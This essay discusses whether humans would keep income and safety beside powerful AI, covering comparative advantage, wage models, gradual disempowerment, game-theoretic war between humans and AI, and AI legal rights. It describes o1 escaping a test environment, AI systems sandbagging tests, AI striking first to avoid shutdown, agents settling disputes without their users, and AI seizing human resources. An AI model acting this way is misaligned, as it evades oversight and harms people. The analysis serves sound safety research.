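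This works only if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. For the venture capitalist, the limit is his own time. For AI, it could be the world's supply of computing power, which human brains don't use. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed that he had called well-paid human work possible, not certain, and that it depends on such a limit.

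Some readers objected that compute would become too cheap for any of this to matter. Smith replied that abundant AI would make society richer, and that people would spend their new wealth, raising the value of AI's best uses. Diverting AI to its worst uses would then mean giving up more value than before, however cheap the chips were.

Even if he is right, people might not live well. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage doesn't settle how much people earn, how many jobs exist or who receives the gains. People could keep an advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is very capable. An especially important assumption is that the weaker party survives whether or not anyone trades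 with it.

### What an hour of work is worth, and what it costs

The figures in this example are invented.

| | Research per hour | Care per hour | Research given up for each unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Human | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 units of research or 50 units of care, while a human can produce 1 unit of research or 5 units of care. The AI is better at both, but the human gives up less research for each unit of care. If they trade one unit of research for one unit of care, the AI gives 5 units of research for an hour of the human's care. Providing that care itself would take the AI a tenth of an hour, enough time to produce 10 units of research, so the trade leaves it 5 units better off. The human gains too, receiving 5 units of research for an hour that would have produced only 1 if spent on research.

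Now count what the human lives on. Suppose the food, land and energy that keep the human alive for that hour could run the AI for r hours instead. If the AI takes them, it makes 100r more units of research and loses the 5 it gained from trade. Taking therefore pays when

100r > 5, or r > 0.05.

That is three minutes of running time. If r is 0.2, taking yields 20 units, four times the gain from trade.

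The calculation leaves out losses from conflict and any concern the AI might have for humans. But those losses would have to be very large to make trading the better option for long. When r is 0.2, taking yields 15 units an hour more than trading, so the AI would make up a loss of 1,500 units in 100 hours.

The human could offer to work for less, but not for less than 0.2 units of research per unit of care, because the human would then get more by doing research directly. At that rate, the AI gains 9 units an hour from trade, and it still gains more by taking above 0.09 hours. Even if the human worked for free, the AI would save only 10 units an hour.

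Progress in AI makes the human's position worse. In the next table, the price and r = 0.2 stay fixed while the AI gets better at both kinds of work.

| AI's output per hour (research or care) | Gain from trade | Gain from taking | Taking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or 50 | 5 | 20 | 3 minutes |
| 200 or 100 | 5 | 40 | 1.5 minutes |
| 1,000 or 500 | 5 | 200 | 18 seconds |

The human keeps the comparative advantage in every row, and the trade is worth as much to the AI as before. But the AI can do more and more with the food and energy the human uses.

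### Horses and sunlight

Motor vehicles replaced horses even though horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Smith explains that the two competed for urban land and for the time of the people who looked after horses, and owners could put both to better use. People could lose out to AI systems in the same way, because both need energy. Smith concedes that if anyone could turn more energy into more compute without other obstacles, it might be profitable to let people starve. He cites cases where distant buyers outbid local people, such as the growing of cash crops in India, which is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions there in the late 1800s.

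He gives two reasons to expect better. First, compute is limited by chip factories as well as energy, and the cost of a factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little. Second, most governments would probably tax the owners of AI or restrict its energy use before people starved. In the repost, he recommends some legal limit on how much land and energy data centres can take.

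Yudkowsky considers what would happen if nobody could impose such limits. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he replies to people who think superintelligent systems would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so many resources. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light, so a system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy if it left a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky argues that the small size of this loss doesn't mean the system would accept it. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

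Yudkowsky compares people buying the sunlight from an AI to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault would have to value the biscuit at more than $77 and be unable to get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, humans would have to produce more with the sunlight, by the AI's standards, than the AI could produce with it. Europeans who arrived in the Americas could have traded with the people living there, but the possibility of trade didn't make those people's labour worth more to the newcomers than their land.

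Yudkowsky and Smith reach different conclusions, but both cite the horses and accept that trade can't protect people who need resources that others could use more profitably. They disagree about who will be in charge. Smith assumes that humans own the AI systems and that governments still govern, though he worries that AI could own its own means of production. Yudkowsky imagines systems that nobody can tax. In Smith's version, people are safe while they can enforce a limit on AI's use of resources, so the limit protects them at least as much as trade does.

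The more varied a society of AI systems is, the more likely it is to contain one with no natural stopping point. Yudkowsky's argument requires only one system that wants all the sunlight, and he thinks competition will produce it, because companies profit from AI systems that solve hard problems and persistence helps solve them. As an example, he describes a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a way into the computer running the test, started the program itself and made it output the answer.

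On the other hand, one system with a little concern for people might be enough to save them. MIRI's article says Arnault could easily spend $77 on anything he wanted. If AI systems trade with each other, a system with a billionth of their total income could buy Earth's sunlight from the rest for less than half its income. This would work only if the others respected its property rights. Yudkowsky also doubts that developers can make any system care about people.

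### Why nobody hires ants

People who think powerful AI wouldn't trade with humans often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, accepts that we don't but disputes the usual explanation that ants have nothing to offer.

She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar. For $5 a day, which would more than cover their food, they could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. They would do even better cleaning inside pipes. Nobody hires them because nobody can tell them what to do or promise them payment, and an ant might not remember the bargain five minutes later. AI systems can talk to people, so they would not face this obstacle.

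A creature that can communicate can also sell its cooperation, even if it has no useful skills. If ants could understand the offer, a householder could leave honey in the garden in return for their staying out of the kitchen, and save the trouble of killing them. AI systems might similarly pay people to move or to stop resisting. In the worked example, the payment would come out of what the AI systems saved by avoiding conflict, so people could demand less as their ability to cause trouble declined.

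Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to us, though she expects that to take some time. Horses are a better comparison for that later stage, because they show that communication can make trade possible without making it worthwhile. People communicated with horses well enough to work with them for thousands of years, but still replaced them when something better arrived.

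### What people add today

Trade requires only that the parties have different relative costs. Complementarity is a stronger condition because the team must do better than either member would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to gain when the human was better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better.

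Those experiments are from 2020 to 2023, so they are outdated as evidence of what AI systems can do. The pattern in their results is more interesting than the average because it fits Amin and colleagues' prediction that people who get no better at using AI will eventually stop improving its results.

A job can survive after a machine takes over its best-known task. The economics site Econlib gives the example of radiologists. Algorithms now read chest X-rays better than radiologists do, even for uncommon diseases, but a radiologist also talks to the patient, consults other doctors and judges whether an abnormality needs treatment. The machine and the doctor therefore complement each other across the whole job, though perhaps not in reading the image. Econlib bases this argument on how hospitals divide the work and doesn't test whether patients do better this way than with more automation.

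This complementarity could also end suddenly. Smith describes an economic model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which human work remains highly complementary to machines until machines can do the last task. People then become poor substitutes for machines, and wages drop sharply, though not to zero. High wages and productive teams before then would not show that the arrangement would last.

### Which contributions might last

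Some human contributions would be useful even to an AI society that cared nothing for people. Only these give machines a reason of their own to keep people around, since the rest are valuable only because other humans want them.

Physical work belongs to the first kind, but only until robots can do it at a reasonable cost, including repairing robots. Such robots would end the dependence that Butler's argument relied on.

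Local knowledge is useful to machines too. A caretaker may know which pipe freezes first, or which neighbour will object to a building site. But people may be able to sell such knowledge only once, because an AI system can store it and copy it to every other system. They would have to keep learning things that machines couldn't discover more cheaply themselves. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss* also expresses doubt that most workers have the unwritten, strategic knowledge that complements AI.

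People might be useful as checkers because they make different mistakes from AI systems. Kim and colleagues found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, so a human reviewer might catch an error that a hundred models would miss. This would give even a self-interested AI society a reason to value human opinions. But the benefit would have to outweigh the errors that people introduce, and developers might get the same variety by building AI systems that differ more from one another.

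Trust and human contact are valuable mainly to other people. Spectators want to watch human athletes struggle, so a faster machine would not replace the athletes. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that this extends far. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. In his view, enough computing power can make up for any such deficit, though it may cost too much to be practical.

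Legal standing can keep people employed even when they add little to the work. If the law requires a person to sign a contract or take responsibility for a diagnosis, somebody has to hire one. The job lasts only as long as the law exists and someone can enforce it.

Customers are useful to a seller only if they can pay. In today's economy, companies need human customers, and most customers need wages. If people no longer earn wages, they can remain customers by owning things or receiving part of what AI systems produce. But an AI society that owned the factories could produce for itself instead of for people. So being customers gives people bargaining power with machines only if they already have an income that the machines can't take.

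### An economy that would not miss its workers

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument about trading with ants. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, asks what people would earn once computers could do all valuable work and the supply of compute kept growing. For each kind of work ω, the amount done is

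X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω).

In this model, L is human labour, Q is compute, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means that α is finite for every kind of work, so AI can do any of it, but not necessarily at a price worth paying.

The model separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work, which likely includes producing energy and growing food, expands too or becomes ever more valuable. Supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, can stay the same size while everything else grows. Restrepo proves that computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

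It would eventually be worthwhile to assign compute even to essential work that people can do, although comparative advantage seems to suggest that people and machines should each specialise. If people did all of one essential kind of work, its output would stay fixed while the machines' output multiplied, and this would hold back everything else. Economists know the same result from trade between a very large country and a very small one, in which the large country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

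Wages then depend on how much compute a worker saves. For people whose most compute-intensive work AI also does, the wage is

W = A × CEU,

where CEU is the compute needed to replace them in that work and A is what a unit of compute can produce. Everyone else earns less than this formula gives, because otherwise it would pay to automate their work too.

In the earlier example, an hour of human care saves the AI a tenth of an hour, enough time to produce 10 units of research. Under Restrepo's assumptions, competition would raise the human's hourly wage to 10 units. The human would earn a living, but the AI would gain nothing from the trade, because it would give up the same 10 units by providing the care itself. No one else would therefore lose anything if the human stopped working.

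Total wages settle at a fixed level while output grows with compute, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo's upper limit on that share is the compute equivalent of all human work divided by that amount plus all machine compute. The table shows this limit for 8 billion people, using his highest estimate of a brain's compute, 10^18 operations per second.

| Machine compute (operations per second) | Highest possible share of income for labour |
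|---|---|
| 10^28 | 44% |
| 10^30 | 0.8% |
| 10^54 (a long-run estimate he cites) | practically zero |

A tiny share of an enormous economy could still be a good income. Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AI, produce as people did before, and earn their old wages.

The zone would have to outbid the AI economy for the land and energy it needs, though. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if such resources are scarce. He adds that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, and that people own the land. Yudkowsky's objection applies here, because people who lost the land would also lose the income from it. Restrepo suggests sharing the income from compute, either through a universal payment or by treating compute as a public resource.

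The other economists who discussed the paper were less confident that workers would gain. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that Restrepo compares full automation with none, while today's economy is already partly automated. Moving from partial to full automation could leave workers worse off. Great inequality could also give the owners of AI so much political power that workers no longer received what their work was worth.

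Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors rose 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, but only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. Graphics chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. The researchers cite an estimate that employing people would stay cheaper for decades in many tasks a computer vision system could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate covers only vision, and better algorithms can substitute for chips, but it shows that people may keep their jobs long after machines can do them.

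How the change happens would affect people as much as its end result. Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually if compute is scarce, as workers move between tasks. If better algorithms are scarce instead, a breakthrough can automate the last task a worker knows how to do, and that worker's wage falls at once.

### Losing influence without an enemy

People who receive an income from machines that others own would lose it if the arrangement that pays them failed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that such arrangements could decay even if AI improved slowly and never tried to seize power.

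People influence economies, cultures and states partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these institutions have always needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human labour and thinking. A government that draws most of its revenue from data centres, for example, has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. Culture also becomes less constrained, because societies whose beliefs left their members unable to work have tended to fail, but a society run by machines could keep going with almost any beliefs. Losing influence in one area can reduce it in another, since people with less money have less say over laws, which affect who has money.

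This could happen without the AI systems being hostile to people, wanting anything from them or agreeing with each other. Each company that replaces its staff may only be trying to keep up with its rivals. Variety among AI systems would not stop the process, and a larger number of competing systems might speed it up.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, accepts that human wages may disappear but denies that humanity as a whole would lose its wealth. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, people can tax those wages or drive them down by making more copies of the systems. Human owners would also still decide which films, news and advice to pay for, so they would keep some control over culture.

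According to the notes, the greater danger is that a small group of people will own nearly everything. The notes express doubt that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose their power by accident if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. They give a rough guess that, if developers solve the technical problem of making AI systems do what people want, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

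This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose control. It does little to reassure people who own no shares in AI companies, because their position would be much the same whether machines or a few hundred owners controlled the economy. Obedient AI systems would not help them either if the systems obeyed the owners. Share ownership protects the rest only if new AI companies sell shares to the public and courts keep upholding shareholders' rights.

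*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes the most plausible version of the scenario it doubts. In this version, about twenty AI developers and hundreds of firms that adapt their models compete for customers, who prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who worry about this use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Others adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. This is again selection, but it acts on people and their opinions as well as on AI systems.

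Gradual change should at least leave time to respond, and the notes recommend dealing with such problems as they appear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. People might interrupt it, for instance by voting for limits on data centres or by going on strike. But strikes work because employers need the strikers. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but not after AGI. If people wait to see whether they need to respond, strikes may no longer be effective.

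## Law and bargaining: proposals for peace between humans and AI systems

While people can still strike or switch the AI systems off, they could use that power to negotiate an agreement that keeps protecting them after the power is gone. Each side would have to prefer the agreement to a fight and trust the other to keep it, but the AI systems would not have to like people or need them.

### Why a deal usually beats a war

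In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, analyzes possible conflict between humans and AI with a model that political scientists use to explain wars between states. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can plan strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans. He doesn't apply the model to far stronger systems, because they would have no reason to bargain with humans.

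Two sides, A and B, want the same resources, worth 1 in total. War destroys a share d of them, and the winner takes the rest. If A would win with probability p, A expects p(1 − d) from fighting and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides prefer a peaceful division if A's share lies between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

If each side is equally likely to win and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each expects to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original resources by fighting. Both therefore gain from any peaceful division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of this range is always d, the fraction that war would destroy, because peace leaves that fraction for the two sides to share.

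The range of deals both sides would accept can disappear if they disagree about who would win. If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war and demands at least that much. Together they demand at least 1.12, more than there is to divide. In this example, a deal is still possible if the sides are only slightly overconfident, as long as their estimates add up to no more than 125 per cent.

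Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree by more than that, because test scores don't translate into a chance of winning a war and there have been no wars between humans and machines to learn from. Biological weapons would not affect AI systems, and attacks on computer networks might matter more than armies. Some people may refuse to believe that AI could be more than an obedient tool, and put humanity's chance of winning at 100 per cent. They would then offer at most 0.2, and an AI side that put its own chance above 25 per cent would reject the offer.

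Either side may also bluff. An AI system might exaggerate its abilities to get a better deal, or deliberately do badly on tests so that people don't see it as a threat. Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, research into how the systems work internally, and war games. These would help both sides agree on their odds of winning a conflict, but they could still fight if both expected those odds to change soon.

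### A promise that the stronger side could break

Suppose humans and an AI side divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. Whoever wins a war in the first period keeps both prizes. The AI side's chance of winning a war is 0.2 in the first period and 0.8 in the second, and war reduces each side's total by 0.1.

If humans fight now, they expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole prize of 1 in the first period. In the second period, the AI side could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it will accept no less, which leaves humans at most 0.3. Peace brings humans at most 1.3 in total, so they do better by attacking.

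The AI side would much rather avoid war now, because it expects only 0.3 from war and 0.7 from peace. If it could bind itself to leave humans 0.6 of the later prize, humans would get 1.6 in total and the AI side 0.4, which is better for both than war. But once the AI side is stronger, it can demand 0.7 whatever it promised. Humans can foresee this, so the promise doesn't stop them from attacking.

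| Cost of war to each side | Humans, war now | Humans, best peace | AI side, war now | AI side, same peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

At a cost of 0.25 each, peace becomes possible. The higher cost reduces both what humans gain by attacking now and what the AI side can extract later by threatening to attack. If p₁ and p₂ are the AI side's chances of winning now and later, and c is the cost of war to each side, humans can accept peace when

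p₂ − 2p₁ ≤ 2c.

In the example, the left side is 0.4, so war has to cost each side at least 0.2. People could also make peace possible by holding the AI side's later chance down to 0.6, and Goldstein recommends capping improvements in AI. He compares the danger to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from becoming stronger. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that rational rivals may be able to keep renegotiating if power shifts gradually. Goldstein is less hopeful about AI because its abilities may improve in sudden jumps, especially if AI systems start to improve themselves.

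The example treats humanity as a single decision-maker. Real governments compete, and one might protect AI systems that another wanted to destroy. The harm to people from a war might also be much greater than 0.1 because, as Goldstein points out, data centres may be inside cities. That would make peace more likely, but it would also make any war much worse.

### Rights to trade, own and sue

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which first appeared as a draft in 2024, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law, humans and AI systems would probably both choose to attack. Their basic model has two players, humanity and one moderately powerful AI system. Each decides once whether to attack the other or leave it alone. They describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which these invented figures illustrate:

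| A side's own choice | Its payoff if the other holds off | Its payoff if the other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold off | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Each side scores one point more by attacking than by staying peaceful, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had attacked. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this to each side expecting an attack and striking first. But in a prisoner's dilemma, each side would attack even if it knew the other was peaceful, so reassurance alone would not help.

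Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by giving AI systems three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm. Humans and AI systems could then make many small deals that benefit both. If this trade is worth 2 points to each side and ends when either attacks, a side that leaves a peaceful partner alone gets 5 points, while one that attacks still gets 4.

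The 2024 version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* adds that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one people have granted to some animals, would do little to prevent conflict. An AI system with only that right would have nothing to sell and no property to lose in a war. The case for economic rights therefore depends on whether the gains from trade would last, not on whether AI systems can suffer. It is doubtful that those gains would last once machines can do everything that people do.

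### Rights that make AI systems stronger

An AI system that can earn money can also buy computing power, hire people and pay lawyers, so the rights would add to the power that makes people afraid of AI. This is a serious problem because, as Goldstein's own paper explains, a bargain that strengthens one side gives the other a reason to reject it. Israel and its neighbours could not easily divide the Golan Heights in 1967, because whoever held the high ground would have a military advantage.

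The two-period example shows how rights could both help and harm. Suppose rights lead to trade that a war would destroy, which raises the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.25 for each side. Humans can then accept peace as long as the AI side's later chance of winning is no more than 0.9. But if AI systems spend their earnings on computing power and raise that chance to 0.95, humans again have a reason for war, because they expect 1.35 from war now and at most 1.3 from peace.

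A government could grant the rights and limit what AI systems do with them. It might tax their income or forbid them to buy computing power, much as governments tax and regulate corporations. But Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, since even limited permission to improve would shift some power to AI systems. He says a bargain over off-switches raises the same difficulty, because accepting an off-switch makes an AI system weaker.

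Enforcement is another problem. A court can make an AI system pay its debts only if someone stronger than the system enforces the court's rulings. A human government could do this in the early years, but later other AI systems would have to. How much the rights benefited people would then depend on whether those systems wanted the same law.

### War between well-meaning sides

Even when trade makes peace the best result for everyone, attacking remains the best response to an attack. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will keep the peace only if it is confident enough that the other will too. In the example with trade, if q is the chance that the other side holds off, holding off has an average payoff of 5q and attacking has an average payoff of 4q + (1 − q). Holding off is better only if q is above one half, so two sides that both want peace may still fight if each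 doubts that the other will hold off.

Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that a general AI system and humanity could be vulnerable to each other, and that all-out war could follow. The AI system might come to see people as a threat to its existence. Totschnig concludes that attempts to control AI could cause the catastrophe they aim to prevent, since a system that expects people to shut it down has more reason to strike first.

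*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) reports Totschnig's view that humanity's best option is to surrender first, because the AI system would then have nothing to fear. He recommends this if the chance that the system is cooperative exceeds a moderate threshold. In the example, the threshold is 20 per cent if humans otherwise expect a war worth 1 to them.

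This figure depends heavily on how bad it would be to surrender to a hostile system. In the example, that outcome has a value of 0, only slightly worse than war. If the value is −20 because a hostile system would kill everyone, the chance of cooperation must exceed 84 per cent. People could not undo the surrender if they had misjudged the system.

Mossakowski and Grass think Totschnig is far too pessimistic. In his model, each side moves only once and humans can only attack or surrender, whereas real people could show over many encounters that they were willing to cooperate. They recommend treating AI systems somewhat as good parents treat children. Developers would start with strong guidance, then negotiate more freedom for a system as it behaved well, hoping it would form its own cooperative norms. Mistakes would come early, when the systems were weak and people could still recover. Humans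 and AI systems might eventually agree on a lasting peace like the one Immanuel Kant proposed for states.

Mossakowski and Grass give the practical example of Cade, a system of several agents built on Claude and OpenClaw. Over about three months, its operator stopped approving its actions in advance and let it send emails and write by itself. Cade also recorded occasions when its training overrode positions it had stated. It noticed and resisted this once, but in six other cases it did not notice at the time. Cade's operator confirmed how the system works, but Mossakowski and Grass could not tell whether it would form stable norms. The case shows that a developer can hand over control in stages, but it provides no evidence about what a powerful system would do with that control.

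Repeated encounters can build trust, as the reply to Totschnig argues, but a hostile system could behave well until it became strong. Good behaviour reassures people only if a hostile system would find it hard to imitate. Giving systems freedom gradually therefore doesn't remove the need to find out what they will do once they are strong.

Both proposals also treat AI as one party. If people surrendered to a thousand systems with different aims, they wouldn't know which of them would rule. A treaty with most of those systems would not bind the rest.

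### One law for systems with different values

Goldstein thinks war could be less likely if AI systems think in very different ways, because they may find it hard to act together. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which one man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty that can't coordinate. But AI systems that can't coordinate an attack would also struggle to negotiate a treaty and make everyone keep it. A shared law might avoid this problem, since each system could accept it for its own reasons.

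In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer law to values*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should choose robots for being capable and law-abiding rather than for their values. He compares this to choosing a country to emigrate to. People would look for a place where they could sell their skills, buy good things cheaply and live without fear of robbery, and would be unlikely to consult a survey of the inhabitants' values.

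He compares humans in a world where robots far surpass them to retirees choosing where to live. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. This argument avoids the weakness of arguments from trade, because people would live on what they owned, not on their work. It works only if the machines keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves.

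In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explains why powerful machines might keep respecting that law. A group that helps to rob another shows everyone how to organise a robbery, and may then become a target itself. If short people killed all the tall people tonight, for example, blond people might be next week's victims. Hanson thinks this is one reason workers don't get together to rob the retired.

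A simple calculation, again only an illustration, shows how strong this fear has to be. Let humans own a share h of all wealth, and let the AI systems seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each system's property grows by a factor of 1/(1 − h). If the seizure leaves a system with a chance s of losing everything in a later one, it gains on average only if

(1 − s)/(1 − h) > 1, or s < h.

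If humans own 1 per cent of everything, an AI system that sees a 1 per cent chance of becoming a later victim itself gains nothing by seizing their property. If humans own less, a smaller perceived risk is enough to deter it. This calculation leaves out the losses from fighting, which would protect humans further. It also assumes that their property would be worth no more in the hands of AI systems, which is unlikely for land and energy.

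Katja Grace's *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes how a law could protect humans even from AI systems that don't care about them. Everyone in a large group commits to defend any member who is attacked. Conspirators then have to win over a majority before anyone reports them, and even those who keep quiet risk punishment. Even almost powerless humans could be safe if enough powerful systems upheld the law and no small group of them could defeat the rest. Secret cooperation among AI systems would weaken this protection by letting conspirators recruit without being exposed.

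People can also check whether an AI system obeys a law more easily than they can check its values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* gives the example of a company inspector, who may struggle to find out whether a firm gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but could hardly hope to work out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by everyone's standards. This advantage is smaller for complex rules, and a very capable system might still find harmful actions that no rule forbids.

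A chapter from Foresight Institute makes a related case for voluntary cooperation among many kinds of intelligence. It argues that a small player surrounded by others with different goals has an interest in upholding their common framework, because it can use the framework to get their help. The players don't have to agree on goals for the whole society. The chapter's model is the US Constitution, whose framers set institutions against one another because they wanted above all to avoid tyranny.

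Foresight Institute concedes that no contract covers every situation, and that human agreements also rely on customs, reputation and shame to help fill the gaps. People are also fairly bad at hiding their motives. AI systems may feel no shame and may be much better at deception, so a law that works tolerably among humans might work among AI systems only with far closer supervision.

### A law that protects only its members

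These arguments give AI systems a reason to want law among themselves, but that law might leave humans out. In a small example from Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, agents held a contest and accepted the result without consulting the users whose work was at stake.

American slavery shows that a legal order can protect its members for a long time while dispossessing others. An article in Fortune (2015) describes a hypothetical future judge who finds a precedent for a case about machines in the slave codes of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The codes were a separate and very unequal body of law that mostly treated slaves as property and gave them few protections, particularly from their owners. A Virginia law of 1705 required parish officials to seize and sell the horses, cattle and pigs that slaves owned. White colonists bought land, made contracts and sued one another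 in court. The US Constitution, despite its checks and balances, later required states to return people who had escaped from slavery.

Robbing one group did not make most white property owners fear that they would be next, because they could all see the boundary of skin colour and trusted one another to stop there. Grace anticipated this danger, arguing that if a minority is distinct enough, the majority can treat an attack on it as a special case, and each attacker can expect the others to join in. The boundary between humans and machines could be at least as clear. In the calculation above, this could bring s close to zero, and AI systems would then gain from robbing humans even if humans owned very little.

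Grace suspected that even hated minorities usually fare better with law than without it, though she had not studied the question closely. The slave codes are a strong counterexample, because courts and patrols helped owners keep people enslaved.

Slavery also shows how such an order can fail. Hanson lists slave revolts among the conflicts that arise between segregated groups. White Americans eventually disagreed so deeply about slavery that they fought a civil war. Their division gave enslaved people powerful allies, and many escaped and joined the Union army. But the slave codes had lasted about two centuries by then, and enslaved people could offer labour and soldiers. Humans with nothing to offer might never find such allies in a divided AI society.

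### A separate state or shared institutions

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson advises making the boundary between humans and AI systems matter less. He thinks the two should live intermingled, so that alliances form around shared interests and include members of both groups. They should also use the same institutions to settle disputes within each group and between the two. Grace likewise favours a wide range of machines, including mixtures of human and machine, and warns against separate laws for the two groups.

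Goldstein wants some boundaries because wars stay limited when both sides recognise the same stopping places, such as a coastline, the difference between soldiers and civilians, or the first use of nuclear weapons. Each side holds back because both have similar things to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, so people could not offer to spare theirs in return. Goldstein suggests creating a balance deliberately, for example by giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica. Governments might also publish a list that treats each human city as equivalent to a particular cluster of computers.

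Giving AI systems their own territory would let them write their own law, but it would also mark the division between them and humans that Hanson and Grace want to blur. Clear borders may help limit a war, but shared institutions are more likely to prevent one, so a separate AI state makes most sense as a fallback if people and AI systems have already failed to live under one law.

Goldstein also suggests making AI systems citizens of existing democracies, which is closer to Hanson's approach. Democracies rarely fight one another, and he hopes to extend that pattern to humans and AI systems. But software can copy itself, so giving each AI system a vote would soon leave human voters in a minority. The AI majority might then legally repeal the laws that protected humans. Sharing courts and markets with AI systems is less risky for people than sharing the vote.

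### When alliances would cross the line

A weak group can have influence if the strong are evenly divided. If two factions of AI systems held 48 and 47 per cent of all power and humans held 5 per cent, either faction could win with human help. If the factions held 60 and 35 per cent, human support would change nothing. Even in the first case, the factions might prefer to divide the humans' share between them. Some of them would be likely to side with people only under several further conditions:

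- Some AI systems share an interest with people that they don't share with other AI systems. A system that manages a hospital for its patients, for example, fails at its task if they die.
- People bring something to the alliance that stays useful as machines improve, such as property, legal authority or control of a power supply.
- Humans and their allies can check each other's promises. People who rely on other AI systems to do the checking need systems that don't all make the same mistakes.
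- The same courts and penalties apply to everyone, so that an AI system that tolerates the robbery of a person weakens its own claim to protection.
- No AI system, or small group of them, is strong enough to ignore the rest.

Lasting differences in values among AI systems help mainly by giving humans possible allies. An AI system also needs a reason to ally with humans rather than with another AI system, and diversity can't supply that reason.

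AI systems can't currently own property or sue. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would loosen these restrictions. An AI system with its own savings would have a reason to want courts that protect everyone's savings, including people's. That reason would be weak if the AI systems around it all ran on the same weights and trusted one another completely, because it would not expect them to steal from it.
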